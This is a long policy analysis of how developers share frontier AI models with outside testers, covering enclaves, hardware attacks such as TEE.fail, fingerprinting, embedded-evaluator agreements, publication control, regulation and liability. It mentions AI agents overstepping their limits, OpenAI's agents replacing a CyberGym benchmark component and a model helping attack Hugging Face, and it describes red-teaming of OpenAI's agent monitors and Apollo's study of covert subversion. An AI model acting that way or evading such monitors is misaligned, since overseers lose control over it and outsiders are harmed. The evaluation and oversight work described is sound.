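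Google thus owned the model, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect, ran the data centre and vouched for the enclave. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still had to trust the company that the enclave was meant to hide them from. The trial gave AVERI more assurance than a contract alone, but considerably less than the full design would have. Using a cloud provider with no stake in the result, as in the 2024 pilot, would help, although the host would then have to trust that provider with its weights.

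The slowdown from Nvidia's enclaves also remains uncertain. Both papers put it below 5%, but Trask and colleagues take that figure from Nvidia's description of the H100 and report no measurement of their own. They also omit the number of prompts, the running time and the scores.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. The 2026 trials used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and according to the earlier pilot's report, the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary details of the model. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next step. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and less laborious before hosts can rely on them at scale.

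According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud can run a language model inside an enclave under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service. If a developer used such enclaves both to test its model and to serve customers, the customers could check that they were using the version the testers had examined. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners.

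### Attacks on the protected hardware

An enclave can be trusted only while the keys in its chip stay secret. In October 2025 researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the keys that sign attestations. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could infer secrets from repeated patterns. With a stolen key, an attacker can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. The attack worked on recent Intel and AMD processors and also undermined attestations for Nvidia's chips.

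Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise these products will stop attacks by someone with physical access to the server. That describes the products fairly, but the gap matters a great deal for joint testing because the company that runs the data centre can attach a device to the host's server, even though a tester in another country can't. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave, but after TEE.fail, a provider might be able to do it alone. Google was the provider in the 2026 trials, so AVERI's protection depended partly on how well Google guarded its servers against its own staff.

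Some attacks need only software. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of a server interfere with a protected program running on it. AMD issued patches. A tester can refuse to send its questions until the attestation shows that the patches are installed, but it has no comparable way to check that nobody has opened the server's case.

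### Limiting what anyone can alter

Partners who run each other's software need to know that nobody has hidden a backdoor in it. Publishing the code lets anyone look for one, and bug bounties, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools, reward outsiders for finding one. But partners usually run a finished program built from the code, and that program may not match what was published. A digital signature shows who released the program, but it offers little protection if that person added the backdoor. With a reproducible build, anyone who builds the program from the same code gets exactly the same file. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

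A contributor of more than two years to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in 2024 because logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Public code allowed him to trace the cause, but nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code. Rebuilding the program from the public repository would probably have shown that the release differed.

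Test questions lose their purpose once published, so partners who share open code store the questions separately, in encrypted files that the public program opens only during the test. Outsiders can't check these files, and a saboteur could hide malicious code in a task's attachments, much as the XZ attacker hid it in test data. To guard against this, the partners can open the files only inside a sandbox or let someone they all trust inspect them. Partners may not need secret questions when their aim is to improve testing methods. UK AISI reports that institutes from several countries used public benchmarks in a joint exercise on AI agents, in which Singapore led the tests on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

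A host that lets testers alter only a disposable copy of its model should also treat the copy's servers as disposable, because an intruder could leave malicious code in the software that runs the model.

Comparing fingerprints shows whether the original has changed. The host computes a fingerprint of the weights before the test, stores it where the tester can't change it, and compares it with a new one afterwards. Partners can check evaluation software the same way. OpenAI's agents replaced a component of the CyberGym benchmark on a shared package server. A program that checked the component's fingerprint before running it would have rejected the altered version.

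Fingerprinting a model file can't detect a backdoor that was there before the first fingerprint, or a change made to the running model in memory but not to the file. But it is cheap, needs no special hardware and reveals almost nothing about the model, so hosts have little reason to skip it.

The table below lists the least access each form of cooperation usually needs and the safeguards that best fit its risks. The access levels are those defined by Charnock and colleagues. The pairings are a judgement based on the evidence above, as nobody has tested these combinations as a whole.

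| Form of cooperation | Least access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a benchmark together | None to any model | Public questions where possible; otherwise encrypted storage and some questions that each partner withholds; no training on partners' files |
| Sharing evaluation software | None to any model | Open code; signed and reproducible builds; fingerprint checks before each run; a sandbox without the partner's other credentials |
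| Querying a model remotely | Part of AL1: questions and answers only | An interface restricted to one test; separate accounts; keys that expire; limits on requests; an enclave if the questions are secret |
| Testing unreleased models or models without safeguards | AL1; AL2 only if the test needs fine-tuning or log-probabilities | All the safeguards for remote queries, with an enclave only for fixed questions; a sandbox that testers check before each run; logs that staff read during the test; a disposable copy for fine-tuning |
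| Working inside the developer's systems | AL2, or AL3 if the test needs activations or gradients; no copy of the weights to take away | Hardware keys; a separate network; least privilege; limits on outgoing data; analysis on the host's machines; fingerprints of the weights before and after |

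## Supervision, contracts and rules for outside testers

Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices read code and talk to staff, and enclaves and expiring keys cannot make them forget what they learn. Developers therefore also rely on escorts, contracts and control over what testers publish. OpenAI tried several of these measures in the summer of 2026, when it let METR and Redwood Research attack the system that monitors its AI agents.

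### The METR and Redwood pilot

The two nonprofits each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI later told them that it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

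OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR published only a broad summary, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. They had agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency in future.

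Keeping the devices on site made it harder to carry files away, and the main drawback for the reviewers was that they could not work elsewhere. Escorts were probably a bigger drawback, because employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague. Keeping the report private was reasonable while the flaws were open, since an attacker could have learned from a detailed account how to avoid the monitors. That reason became weaker once OpenAI had fixed the flaws. The rule against disclosing the redactions is the hardest to justify. If the reviewers could say that OpenAI removed two passages about its software, they would reveal almost nothing about the software, and readers would know that the summary was incomplete.

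OpenAI could easily check whether the repairs worked by inviting the same two people back to try the same attacks. They had assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot, so the October summary described an earlier version of the system.

METR had done similar work at Anthropic, where one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. METR published the results in March 2026. Two leading developers have therefore let outsiders look for weaknesses in their internal defences and report publicly that they found some, which suggests that secrecy is not the companies' only concern.

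### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms in more detail. METR's work concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

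| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; interviews only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One run; a narrower study than METR had proposed |
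| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which the parties do not define | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

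Apollo had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so four months is a great improvement. The agreements are more restrictive about what assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the NPR report carried by WXPR, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

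OpenAI has some good reasons to keep its messages private, since they presumably include personal matters, legal advice and plans for unrelated products. But employees often discuss a failure informally before anyone writes a report about it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw several warnings without realising how serious they were, and an outsider would struggle to discover such a mistake from official documents. OpenAI could limit assessors' searches to the channels where staff discuss safety. thezvi points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

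OpenAI asked Apollo to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The narrow scope matters because supporting the first three claims requires a much wider search than refuting them. One clear example would refute any of the three, but subversion could occur in a training run or deployment that Apollo never sees.

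Apollo complained less than three weeks after the announcement. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Alex Meinke, its head of research, as saying OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo might still discover subversion, but it could not conclude much if it found none.

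The public at least knows about the disagreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Explaining these reveals none of OpenAI's secrets and lets readers judge how much a favourable report would mean.

### OpenAI's dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators.

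The former employees have focused on OpenAI's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that week, and asking colleagues why the talks were happening when Altman had already committed to employee-like access. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. All three said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

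Both accounts could be true, since one concerns what the employees shared and the other what OpenAI had promised. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what information the employees shared and with whom. Even a justified dismissal may discourage other employees from talking to assessors, particularly if they are unsure what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a rule on which subjects staff can discuss with an approved assessor without asking permission.

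The law gives such employees limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to some colleagues, but it does not list outside evaluators among the people they can report to.

### Control over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed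 having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice, so OpenAI either regarded the pilot as an exception or changed its terms afterwards.

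METR's past reports show how much the terms vary. METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also required approval of a narrower review of its experiments on whether someone could fine-tune an open model for dangerous purposes (METR, 2025). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text. Approval by a communications team is hard to justify as a security measure, because a security engineer could identify the secrets just as well and would have less reason to care how the company looked.

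Secrets can stay hidden without such approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their most capable internal models to METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a short statement in the report, METR says that, except where explicitly noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether the redactions matter without learning what was removed.

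Apollo's agreement similarly lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo must either establish it independently or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard to request an attestation. Since only a limited number of people are approved to speak to Apollo, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it.

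Even under a good contract, the two sides can disagree about what to publish, because a trade secret can also be the main finding. Suppose a tester discovers that a profitable training method teaches a model to conceal its mistakes. The developer could reasonably call the method confidential, but the tester could not explain the danger without describing it. They could agree beforehand on a neutral expert who would read each side's version of the report and decide how much detail the public needs. Without such an agreement, the developer usually gets its way because it can refuse the tester's next request for access.

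### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but that the details of access and reporting were not yet settled. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

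An evaluator can be useful even if the company it assesses pays it directly, as companies pay the accountants who audit their finances. But American law restricts the other services an accounting firm can sell to a public company it audits, so that the firm isn't lenient in its audit to protect other income. A group of evaluators made the same argument in an open letter that more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed by October. They wrote that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to be the kind of business they meant.

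Goodfire's independence is also open to question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal may show that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but OpenAI's researchers are still the main audience for its work.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR could pay for that use with money from other funders, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it has no substitute for access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

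### How much access testers should have

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately and can say little about why a failure happened. White-box access also lets an auditor use gradients to search for harmful inputs. They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to training methods, data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor trace a fault to its cause. To protect the developer, they suggested specialised interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal agreements.

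By January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels, researchers were arguing about how to organise deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. It called for auditors to examine a company's practices as well as its models. Testing a model cannot show whether the company's staff would respond to an alarm.

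METR said in October that outside experiments on unreleased models would ideally come with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave protection against blind spots as one reason for admitting outsiders. That is also a reason not to let the host choose all the data and interviewees, because it may overlook the same things when choosing them.

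The main argument for restricting evaluators' access is that a developer could lose a lot. An embedded evaluator may see how the developer trains its best model, and can remember an idea without copying a file. Once a rival knows the idea, the developer cannot undo the damage. None of the cases described above is a confirmed instance of an evaluator passing an idea to a rival, but few people have had such access.

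The leak risk that outside testers add depends on how many people already have the information. In an invented example, 1,000 employees can see it, and each has the same small chance of leaking it. Giving six outsiders access would increase the expected number of leaks by 0.6% if they were just as likely to leak it as employees, and by 6% if each were ten times as likely. But if only 12 employees had access, adding six outsiders would increase the expected number by 50% even if they were no more likely to leak it. The argument that testers add little risk is therefore strong for ordinary internal documents but weak for the most closely guarded ones.

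More access does not help much if testers lack the time to use it, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found when they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. But they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Testers cannot always name the documents they need before the work begins, so a contract could start with limited access and set out how the tester can request more, give the host a deadline to answer, and allow the tester to publish any refusal.

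### What the controls cost

Most controls have milder forms that still protect the host's secrets, and the following table compares them. The drawbacks and alternatives are a judgement based on the arrangements above, since nobody has compared these controls experimentally.

| Control | What it protects | Cost to testing or independence | Less costly form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts and observers | Rooms, screens and conversations outside the agreed subject | Employees speak less freely; the host learns what testers suspect | Escorts in shared areas, but private interviews |
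| Host's devices that stay on site | Files | Testers lose their own tools and may expose their secret questions to the host | Agreed software on the devices; an enclave for secret questions |
| Ban on working at two laboratories at once | Ideas a person could carry to a rival | Fewer qualified testers and fewer comparisons between developers | A ban on individuals, with separate teams inside one organisation |
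| Approval of each team member | Secrets that an unreliable person might leak | The host can exclude its critics | Objections only on stated security grounds, with an outside referee |
| A list of approved employees | Unrelated projects | Testers may never meet the people who know about a problem | Testers choose interviewees; the host can mark subjects as closed |
| Redaction | Technical details | Readers may lose the evidence for a conclusion | Redaction only of named kinds of secret; testers explain the effect |
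| Approval of the whole report | Anything the host dislikes, secret or not | Testers cannot publish an unwelcome finding | A fixed period for comments, after which testers decide |

The ban on working at two laboratories could also limit developers' choice of testers. OpenAI now has agreements with four of the better-known assessors. If the ban applied to whole organisations, a developer that signed up the best testers would leave its competitors with the rest. A ban on individuals avoids this problem, but it works less well for a small organisation where everyone talks to each other.

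Hosts could adopt most of the milder forms without giving up any technical protection. They would lose some control over their reputations, which they may dislike more than they admit. A few of these forms also create risks. In a private interview, an employee might reveal a secret that an escort would have stopped them from mentioning. But accidentally telling an evaluator who is under a confidentiality agreement is much safer than telling a journalist.

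### Who vets the testers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI can often approve each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. A developer has good reason to ask whether a tester has ties to a competitor or a foreign government. But it also has a motive to reject competent critics, and outsiders would struggle to tell why it rejected a tester if it gives no explanation. Governments can vet their own testers through security clearances, though these may not reassure a foreign developer.

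Testers' computers need vetting as well, because even a well-funded evaluator is a target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. In February, it had published a general description of how it protects confidential material. Its disclosure of the incidents sets a useful example, since a host can better judge a tester that reports its failures.

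The European Union's Code of Practice sets basic criteria for external evaluators, who should have expertise in the risk under study, skill in testing models and suitable security procedures. They should also agree to protect any confidential business information they need to access. Developers apply these criteria themselves. An independent body could instead check each tester once for all developers, which would spare small organisations repeated inspections and make it harder for a host to use security as a pretext for refusing access.

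### What European and American rules require

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the Code commit to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models before release, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is understandable because there are few testers, but it also exempts a developer whose terms no qualified evaluator will accept.

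The Code gives more protection to evaluators who study a model after its release. Developers should give some of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and should not train on their questions without permission. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy cannot let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the danger. This rule gives the developer time to fix a flaw and then lets the evaluator publish. It doesn't clearly apply to most of the work under OpenAI's November agreements, which concerns models in training or internal use.

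The EU's AI Act goes further than the Code because it does not depend on the developer's consent. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the information the developer has provided is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request. From 2 August 2026, it can fine developers that refuse access up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and experts must keep trade secrets confidential.

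These powers are much stronger than anything a nonprofit can negotiate, but the Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The AI Office may therefore have no authority over a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, even though a model of this kind helped attack Hugging Face.

American developers face mostly voluntary commitments. Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026. The one-page accord does not set out how the reviews should work, as The Indian Express notes. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, because the accord sets no standard of access for the agreements to meet.

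The separate federal framework for testing hacking abilities is no easier to judge, because its text was still unpublished in September. Outside researchers could not check what it requires of testers, including any protections against insiders. Secrecy about a particular test can be justified, but publishing the rules on vetting and confidentiality would reveal little to an attacker. California requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it involved none.

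### Who is liable

A confidentiality agreement lets a host sue a tester who leaks its secrets, but the host is unlikely to recover its loss. Even METR's $71 million in commitments, a large sum for a nonprofit, is small compared with the value of a leading model. Unlimited liability would mostly deter small testers without compensating anyone. A contract could instead cap damages for honest mistakes, require insurance up to that cap, and leave the tester fully liable for deliberate theft.

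American trade-secret law also limits what a host can punish. A person is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but it does not permit them to publish the secret, and it helps little when a dangerous practice breaks no law.

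It is less clear who is liable for damage to outsiders. A victim of a break-in by a tested model would probably have to show that the developer, the tester or both had been negligent, and two companies that share a test can each blame the other. New European product liability rules, due to apply from December 2026, cover software, but only individuals can claim under them. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service. A company attacked by an unreleased model would therefore have to rely on other laws. California has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case may help establish what a developer owes the public when its own test goes wrong, but it may not settle what an outside tester owes.
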